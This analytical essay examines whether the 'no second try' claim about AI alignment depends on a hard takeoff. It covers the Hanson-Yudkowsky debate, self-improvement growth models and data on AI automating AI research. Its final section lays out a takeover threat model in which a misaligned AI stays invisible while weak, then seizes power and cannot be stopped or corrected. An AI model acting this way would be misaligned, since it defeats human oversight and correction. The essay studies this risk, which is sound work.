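# Does the claim that AI alignment must work on the first try depend on a fast takeoff?

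## The 2008 debate and the claim that there would be no second try

Alignment is the task of getting an AI to have goals and behaviour that its makers, or humanity, would endorse. Some researchers hold that people get only one attempt at aligning a sufficiently powerful AI, because nobody could undo the first serious failure, learn from it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, argued for this no-retries claim in 2008, when he expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it would overpower the world before anyone could react. So far, AI has improved over many years through many successive systems, which people have been able to test and correct. It therefore matters whether the claim still holds if AI improves gradually.

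Yudkowsky made his case in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They had a first exchange in June 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, and argued there at length through November and December, mostly in alternating posts, with a few guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated again, live, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. MIRI collected the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the live debate in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which is the main record. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI's sudden rise in ability.

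Early on, Hanson noted that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013), describing the e-book on a personal blog, gave a similar account in which Hanson thought an intelligence explosion of Yudkowsky's kind quite unlikely, Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely unless civilisation collapsed first, and both accepted that they might be wrong. Hanson also told the Jane Street audience that somebody ought to be working on the possibility of such an explosion. So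 they were arguing mainly about how AI would grow. The claim that there would be no second try was part of what made the answer important, but they seldom debated it on its own.

### The terms of the debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky called the goal of alignment "Friendly AI", but he and Hanson at first used the word differently. Hanson used "friendliness" for the way the winner of a technological race might treat the losers. Yudkowsky objected that he meant an AI's ultimate values and the behaviour that follows from them. A mind more powerful than any other could be Friendly in his sense, provided it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson later separated the question of whether the people behind a successful project would treat everyone else decently from the question of whether the creatures they built would cooperate with their creators or rebel. Yudkowsky answered, "without the tiniest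 trace of hesitation", that his concern was rebellion, which is the problem people now call alignment.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement to drive it, with an AI improving its own design and thereby becoming better at finding the next improvement. In ordinary technical progress, engineers build better computers, which help them somewhat, but their brains stay the same. If each round of self-improvement makes a larger one possible, ability grows faster and faster, and the result is an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky added that an explosion need not involve AI, since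 people with brain implants might design better implants, but he thought that an AI rewriting its own code would be the purest and fastest form. A hard takeoff, or foom, is a takeoff that lasts between hours and a few years and results mainly from the AI improving itself.

Takeoff can also be local or global. In a local takeoff, one AI or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, many developers, firms and machines improve together because they trade and copy each other's advances. Whether a takeoff is local depends partly on how fast the leader improves relative to everyone else. A listener at the Jane Street debate asked whether a quick rise from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times human effectiveness would make a local takeoff more likely. Both debaters said it would, all else being equal, but Hanson pointed out that a year is a long time in an economy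 that doubles every month.

### Two forecasts

Yudkowsky usually pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had taken from someone else. In this scenario, a small team finds a few deep insights into how intelligence works, combines them with other researchers' published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then makes most of the further improvements itself, and goes from an unimpressive research project to something that can outmatch the rest of the world combined. If its builders understood it only shallowly, as Yudkowsky expected by default, people could not live with its goals.

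Hanson usually summarised Yudkowsky's forecast as a matter of weeks, and in a 2013 restatement he used a weekend as his example. Yudkowsky's timetable was looser. He allowed that researchers might need some years to push an AI up to the critical point, and he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. People often remember the forecast as a claim about a single afternoon.

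Hanson expected a change on a similar scale, but with growth speeding up across the whole economy. He thought the first machines of human ability would probably be emulations, which are detailed scans of human brains that run as software. Whether emulations or hand-coded AI came first, he pictured a large population of machines with many owners, doing different work, and improvements leaking or being sold from one group to the next. He based this on history, counting about four earlier jumps to faster growth: animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the transition would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to every month.

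*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling of the debate, describes Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky as expecting a takeoff lasting a few hours to a few years. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky's view, but it makes Hanson's takeoff sound much slower than the one he described. If the economy doubled every month, a government could not take a decade to write safety rules. Hanson said at Jane Street that growth could be very fast on a world scale and that the issue was how local it would be. The same essay correctly notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which counts against Hanson's guess about which technology would come first. It is weaker evidence against his view that growth would be shared, because he also described a version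 in which ordinary AI developers work to common standards, compete for customers and build on one another's material.

The audience at Jane Street voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had done. Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion, as Yudkowsky did, and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it, 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson remarked that one could probably infer little about him from his relative gain, since contrarians usually win such debates. The vote was about concentration of power, so a listener could have agreed with Hanson and still thought that a badly aligned AI economy would give humanity no second chance.

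### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the November exchange with an imaginary company. Tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, as when tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve rapidly for a while. Hanson thought such bursts usually run out quickly. He wrote that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

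Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a plan from UberTool Corp, a company that believes it has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to spend millions developing them, with each generation of tools helping its team build the next. It might sell a few minor patents along the way, but it would keep the main improvements for its own tool developers until its costs had fallen so far that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince his readers that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

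UberTool is the foom scenario with people still involved, which made it a good test. Yudkowsky considered the comparison and answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He added that farming was too low a standard.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build tools that would make them better at their work, including building tools. He led a skilled team that pursued the plan for years, and in 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, most of which the public didn't use until decades later. Hanson argued that this was close to an ideal UberTool, because Engelbart had understood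 the most powerful invention of his century early and in detail, and had a working team with a head start on nearly everyone.

Engelbart never claimed that his project was a bid for dominance, and it brought his team very little dominance. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If a small team with better tools could suddenly displace everybody else, he said, people in 1968 should have worried about how friendly Engelbart's team was. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be a more reasonable worry.

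This is a fair challenge, but it is only one case, and the improvers in it were human. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. The tools raised the team's engineering speed a little, but too little to produce the further improvement needed to keep the process going. Engelbart, Yudkowsky wrote in a comment, "wasn't running on his own chips", as an AI that redesigned itself would be. The Engelbart case therefore shows that a promising loop can stall when the minds inside it stay fixed, but not what happens when the minds improve as well. The two went on to argue mainly about whether that difference is large enough to produce a runaway.

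### Learning from failure

The no-retries claim is an ordinary point about engineering. Most technologies became safe through failures that left people alive to learn from them. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up in the air, killing everyone on board. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurised another Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it split. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, and aircraft makers changed how they designed and tested cabins. A correction cycle is one such round of noticing a failure, finding its cause, fixing it and checking the fix. Flying is safe today because engineers have been through many of these cycles.

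The Comet crashes killed everyone on board, but the fault could be corrected because everyone else was still alive, in charge of the aircraft industry, and able to ground the remaining planes. The no-retries claim is that a serious alignment failure in a sufficiently powerful AI could not be corrected this way, because an AI with the wrong goals and enough power to pursue them would not let people switch it off, study it and build a better one. The claim covers only the first failure that leaves nobody able to make repairs. Weaker systems can fail any number of times, and their makers can repair them in the usual way.

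Yudkowsky briefly made the claim in 2008 that there would be no second try. He wrote that careful AI researchers differ from others in how well they understand that "a single misstep could be fatal", and he warned against relying on "luck and later correction". He ruled out later correction largely because he expected a hard takeoff.

Many readers since have found that connection natural, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes it explicit. In a slow takeoff, people would see the transformation coming, could test AIs slightly below human level, and would not have to get everything right ahead of time. In a fast one, they would have to work out the whole theory of alignment without trial and error and have it ready when the first such AI appeared. If the no-retries claim depends entirely on a hard takeoff, then evidence for gradual progress is evidence that people will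 get further tries.

The original debate suggests that the no-retries claim may not depend entirely on a fast takeoff. When Hanson argued in December 2008 that AI projects would keep pace with one another, Yudkowsky replied that this was the easier half of the argument, since the AIs might all stay level with each other and still leave humans behind. He raised the point again at the end of the Jane Street debate, as something he and Hanson had not gone into. A world of many AIs, none of them far ahead, might also reach a state that people could not reverse. But Yudkowsky had built his 2008 case around the single AI in the basement, and he did not work out then whether the no-retries claim would hold without it.

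Two questions remain. In 2008, how much did the claim depend on the speed of takeoff, one project's lead, and self-improvement? And if AI advances without a hard takeoff, what else could make the first serious failure final?

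## Whether self-improving AI would run away

Engelbart's tools made his team slightly better at building tools, and then the improvement stopped. An AI that improved itself might stall too or keep accelerating, depending on how much further improvement each improvement made possible. Yudkowsky explained why he expected acceleration in several posts in the first week of December 2008, and Hanson replied over the following days. Economists have since restated the question so that they can partly answer it with data.

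### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky began with a bond, as an example of how feeding output back into input changes the shape of a growth curve as well as its slope. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where m is the yearly interest. If they buy more bonds with the interest instead, their income depends on how much has already come in, so dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially, as e^(m·t).

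He thought that human science resembled the reinvested bond. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, so researchers of fixed ability have produced roughly exponential progress. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would add a second loop by also improving its ability to do research. In *Hard Takeoff*, he applied this to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power, which he took to happen every 18 months. Growth was exponential while humans did the research, and he thought it would be very odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research themselves.

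Three days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he worked through a toy model in which chip engineers are emulations running on the chips they design, so they think faster as the chips get faster. Let y be their total thinking time so far, in units chosen so that chip speed is e^y. This is Moore's law measured in thinking time instead of calendar time. Thinking time builds up at the speed of the chips, so dy/dt = e^y, where t is calendar time. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point, and y goes to infinity as t approaches C.

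With C = 1, chip speed is 1/(1 − t). It starts at 1 and reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. If the engineers kept thinking at human speed, it would be only about 2.7 at t = 0.99. One unit of t is about 26 months if human-speed engineers double chip speed every 18 months. With the faster-thinking engineers, the chips would be twice as fast after 13 months, ten times as fast after 23 months, and a hundred times as fast a little over two months after that.

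Yudkowsky did not think anyone could do infinite computation in finite time, and he expected physical limits to slow the growth eventually. He said the model was not the tiniest bit realistic. It covers faster minds, and he thought smarter minds would matter more. He wanted it to show the difference between a strong loop and a weak one. His test was to ask what would happen if someone suddenly changed the output. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 19 if Intel's human engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, and fall to 17 if they received computers from ten years ahead. If the emulated engineers received chips six doublings ahead, their progress would immediately run 64 times faster. By this test, chip design in 2008 had only a weak loop. Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to think chip designers depended on the latest chips more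 than Yudkowsky supposed.

### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall quickly or to run away. Steady progress would require what he called an "exactly right" law of diminishing returns. If each round of improvement yields 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds ten times the first, and after fifty rounds progress has almost stopped. If each round yields 1.1 times as much as the one before, then after fifty rounds each round yields more than a hundred times the first gain. Progress stays steady only if the multiplier stays very close to 1, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that while the AI was changing its own design.

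I. J. Good's idea had become more precise, but growth does not have to either explode or stop. For example, if dy/dt is the square root of y, then y grows as the square of time. It keeps growing without ever exploding, although its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The same is true if dy/dt is y raised to any power between 0 and 1. Growth at an exactly constant percentage rate would be a coincidence, but a soft takeoff does not have to be exactly exponential.

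Yudkowsky based his forecast only partly on the equations. He doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because he expected sudden jumps that a feedback loop would magnify.

One possible jump was in hardware, since an AI that was improving itself slowly might rent far more computing power or take over badly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. But every later improvement would also run on all of that hardware, and might be enough to keep the process going. He noted that brain size had grown about fivefold in five million years of human evolution, while an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

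Insight could cause another break in the curve. Yudkowsky expected this break, and the main acceleration, to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it, well enough to rewrite both a standard textbook and its own code.

He also thought general intelligence might have a threshold. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, and a human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate as large as a human, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. A few last changes to an AI's design might make a similar difference. He called this a light suggestion, because the human and chimpanzee lines had been separate long enough to accumulate many changes. He put more weight on the overall pace of brain evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the step before it, so natural selection had apparently not met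 steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson agreed that such loops exist but doubted that they would dominate. Dozens of factors usually grow together, and many of them speed each other up, yet total growth has been exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can pick two factors that help each other, leave out everything else, including diminishing returns, and write equations that go to infinity. A real foom would require a loop much stronger than all the effects that slow it down.

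Yudkowsky replied, much as he had about Engelbart, that the minds behind the historical record could not redesign themselves. This is a good reason to expect a different curve, but it does not establish how strong the new feedback loop would be.

Hanson then estimated how much the AI would have to improve to take over the world. He measured ability as total capacity to do things, much as economic output measures it. The world has about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so he reasoned that the AI would need roughly that many orders of magnitude more ability than one human, and it would start far below one human. He put the total increase at over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or some sixty doublings (twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66). He did not see where so many doublings would come from. If someone found twenty deep insights in a row and each doubled the system's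 ability, the total gain would be 2^20, or about a million, which is only six of the twenty orders of magnitude.

He had not seen even twenty such insights in AI research, where people kept rearranging the same few ideas about architecture. In a later post he compared minds to cities. New York works because people got many details right over a long time, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that suddenly outcompetes all the others. He thought minds would improve just as gradually, because their parts depend on each other in too many ways for anyone to redesign the whole at once.

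Yudkowsky did not accept the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Once people had brought an AI to the critical point, he expected it to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and to make the remaining gains afterwards. Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would cover even the top of that range. The dispute was then more about whether an AI that had made those doublings could build such machinery almost unnoticed and overpower everyone with it than about the number of doublings. Hanson thought this scenario assumed an extreme degree of intelligence.

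Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how hard it would be to improve on human thinking. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has many visible flaws, and that scientists spend most of their effort on red herrings, bad ideas and interruptions. He thought that correcting these flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without any idea how to make a car. His reply is strong because an intelligence explosion depends on how much work it takes to design better minds, and the flaws show only that such minds are possible.

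### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question about returns on investment, namely how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. He presented the report as a more compact successor to his debate with Hanson.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given k = 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth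 of a second. The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as how much growth it produces. A round of self-improvement would be short if the AI only had to rewrite its own software, and long if it had to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If k is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. If k is slightly above 1, the world economy gradually speeds up, with no single AI contributing much of the total. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is the hard takeoff he had argued for in 2008. He admitted that nobody understood the design of minds well enough to calculate k, and asked for models that could at least rule out some of the possibilities.

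### The condition for a runaway

Economists now approach this with a standard model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both build on it. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress because some of their work is duplicated. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

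While humans do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which means that the ratio λ/β, usually called r, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, so if it is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run.

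Yudkowsky's model of emulated engineers is a special case of the equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Chip speed in his model grows at a rate equal to its own square. Hanson complained that the model left out diminishing returns, and the evidence supports him on that point. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort, so Moore's law did not come from a constant group of engineers thinking at a constant speed.

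But a runaway does not require β to be 0. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and growth accelerates until something else stops it. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before, so if the first took six months, software would become a thousand times as efficient in a little under four years. With Yudkowsky's exponents, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the same thousandfold gain takes about a year. An r above 1 covers a wide range of takeoffs, many of which would look gradual for a long time.

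### What the data give for the ratio

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. Tadepalli found that efficiency had been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research effort, measured by staff numbers at the leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

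Other researchers have based their estimates on different kinds of software. Writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looks at several areas of AI, and *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses data on computer vision. Tadepalli collected these estimates alongside his own.

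| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 | Doubling times in several domains |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

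Almost all the ranges include 1, so the data can't show which side of the threshold AI software is on. They do count against the more confident positions of 2008. If self-improvement were bound to fizzle, we would expect estimates well below 1, and a ratio of about 1 is close to the middle course that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. The measurements are also poor. Ho and Whitfill warned that researchers can measure the inputs and outputs of AI research only very imperfectly, and Tadepalli found that estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten between sources.

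Using a single ratio also means assuming that quantity can make up for any loss of quality, so that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli considered this implausible. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Hanson's models in 2008, pointing out that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

Tadepalli therefore separated efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A runaway requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but research still has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the supply of AI labour does not grow, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

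Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gave a capability ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold, although the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of his simulations, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli stressed that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The outcome depended heavily on efficiency growth. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion,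 while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

These calculations assume that more AI researchers can make more progress with the same chips. But AI researchers have to run experiments, which also use computing power. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million more researchers would mostly wait for computing power.

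Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a runaway could proceed on a fixed stock of chips. In the other model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, needed in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The choice between the models depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small systems and trust the results for large ones.

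Some evidence suggests that this does not always work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found in 2025 that better algorithms had raised training efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only about 1.5 times at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms but benefit little from them. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit and the one on experiments, so his 49% applies only if neither is decisive.

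Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further improvements to that process can't make much difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth like this, because AI is better at tasks where it can easily check the result. This is close to Hanson's view that many factors have to grow together. The argument is less reassuring if AI goes on to learn the remaining tasks, since each spurt would then start before the last one had quite ended.

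More chips would ease the limit. Cunningham and colleagues include in their model an economic loop in which AI earns money that buys more computing power, which makes better AI. This loop could sustain an acceleration even where software alone could not. But factories and power stations take years to build, so the loop would act with a delay, like Fermi's delayed neutrons, and a takeoff that depended on it would be slower than one based on software alone.

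### AI research at the leading laboratories

The models do not establish how much AI already contributes to its own improvement. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the most detailed figures. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer at the company was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

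In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model that spring, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Two METR studies give good reason for caution about such answers. A 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 experiment with experienced software developers found that AI slowed them down.

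Direct tests are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In this part of AI research, AI went from useful to far better than humans within a year, though this kind of task has a clear score and quick feedback.

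In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and measured success by how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power. The agents proposed and ran every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

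Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results show that Claude's judgement was improving, but not that it was better than the researchers', because Anthropic had picked moments when the humans chose badly. In June 2026 Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and skilled humans in deciding which problems to work on.

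Cunningham and colleagues used the survey figure to check whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold gain in productivity was real, it amounts to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

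This is the best available evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by the summer of 2026. The calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues said. It also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful per point, so the most recent value was probably higher than 9%. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that he saw a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

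In the growth models, full automation of this kind leads to a runaway only if the returns are high enough. Even if an AI designed its successors without human help, each one could still be harder to improve than the last. Good, by contrast, thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### How the 2008 forecast has fared

Yudkowsky's central idea was that AI would take over AI research, making past growth a poor guide to the future. This idea has held up well. AI now does much of the work at the laboratories that build it, and the length of the tasks it can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. AI's contribution to AI research does not explain all of that acceleration, because computing power also grew. One estimate that Tadepalli used attributes slightly less than half of the growth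 in task length to better software.

His account of how AI would get there has done worse. On 3 December 2008 he listed the paths his theory allowed. He most feared that a mind less intelligent than its programmers would rapidly improve itself to the level of a very smart human and then far beyond. He thought it less likely that programmers would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it was still unable to do AI theory, and he wrote that this would count against him to some degree. This second path describes AI up to about 2025 fairly well. Human researchers made most of the improvements, and the systems ran on enormous numbers of chips from early on, so they could not suddenly find thousands of times as much hardware on the internet.

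AI has been gaining the ability to do AI research one task at a time. It became better than humans at speeding up code while it was still worse at choosing research problems. Developers can measure this progress as it happens, as Fermi measured neutron activity in the first reactor.

On Yudkowsky's theory, programmers could not push an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart human, to somewhat beyond human ability, without setting off an intelligence explosion. AI progress has not yet fully tested this. Slow progress before the critical point does not refute the theory, because Yudkowsky had allowed for it.

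If a runaway does begin, it would be slower, on current estimates, than the one Hanson attributed to him. Davidson and Houlden guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than a year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years' progress into that time. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. At three years of progress per year, developers who took four months to correct a serious fault in an AI would by then be dealing with systems a year more advanced.

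## How a runaway was supposed to rule out a second try

Developers who are a year behind their own systems still know the systems exist and can try to repair them. The runaway that Yudkowsky described in 2008 would have left people without that chance. He never set out his reasoning step by step. Hanson came closest to doing it for him in *Stuck In Throat*, a post of 30 November 2008, where he restated Yudkowsky's position to say which parts he found hard to accept.

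### The argument in four premises

Hanson's restatement and the comments and posts that Yudkowsky wrote around it contain four premises:

1. The AI goes from weak to overwhelming faster than people can respond.
2. It does so inside one project, where the rest of the world does not see it.
3. Its behaviour while it is weak does not reveal what it will want when it is strong.
4. Once it is strong, nobody can stop it.

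If all four are true, the AI's values have to be right before the takeoff starts.

Yudkowsky made the point about speed most forcefully at the end of *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, posted on 3 December. He wrote that people could not count on warning or on time to react, since computers already ran much faster than human thought. He warned against "luck and later correction", which he said might work in childhood but not on what he called adult problems, where "the price of one mistake can be instant death". He therefore thought survival would require carefully crafting the first superintelligence, the first AI far more capable than any human.

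In the same post he argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade improvements, so an AI's gains would mostly stay inside the project that built it. On this view, Hanson wrote, the AI would start off slow, quiet and "rather invisible to the world" while it was stupid, and could take over without warning once it was smart. It would never be both visible enough to alarm people and weak enough for them to stop.

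Hanson took Yudkowsky to believe that people could learn little about an AI's eventual aims from its behaviour while it was far below human level. Yudkowsky made a more limited claim on 11 December, when he wrote that testing was not enough to guarantee that programmers had given an AI the values they intended.

Hanson also attributed to Yudkowsky the view that an AI much smarter than humans would be "basically impossible to contain or control". Yudkowsky had explained in a comment the day before why such an AI would use its power. He imagined an AI with the wrong goals that had just acquired a decisive lead, for example by being the only one with nanotechnology. If it shared its technology and traded, it would get 10 units of whatever it valued, and if it took over the universe, it would get 1,000. The numbers were illustrative, but he thought the choice was obvious. Hanson replied that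 an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

Besides the four premises, the argument needs the assumption that the AI's values will probably be wrong unless somebody takes great care over them. Yudkowsky firmly believed this, and expected an AI with randomly chosen goals to turn the galaxies into something like paperclips. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on these scenarios, describes the AI in them as certain to be badly misaligned unless someone first makes a technical breakthrough. This assumption is about how hard alignment is, and it could be true or false at any speed of takeoff.

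Hanson accepted that the conclusion followed from these premises. He agreed that if nobody could prevent all other attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose goals were known and carefully chosen. A day later he added that, on Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition. He found the speed hardest to believe. He wrote that the key issues came from a timescale so much shorter than the teams' lead times and reaction times.

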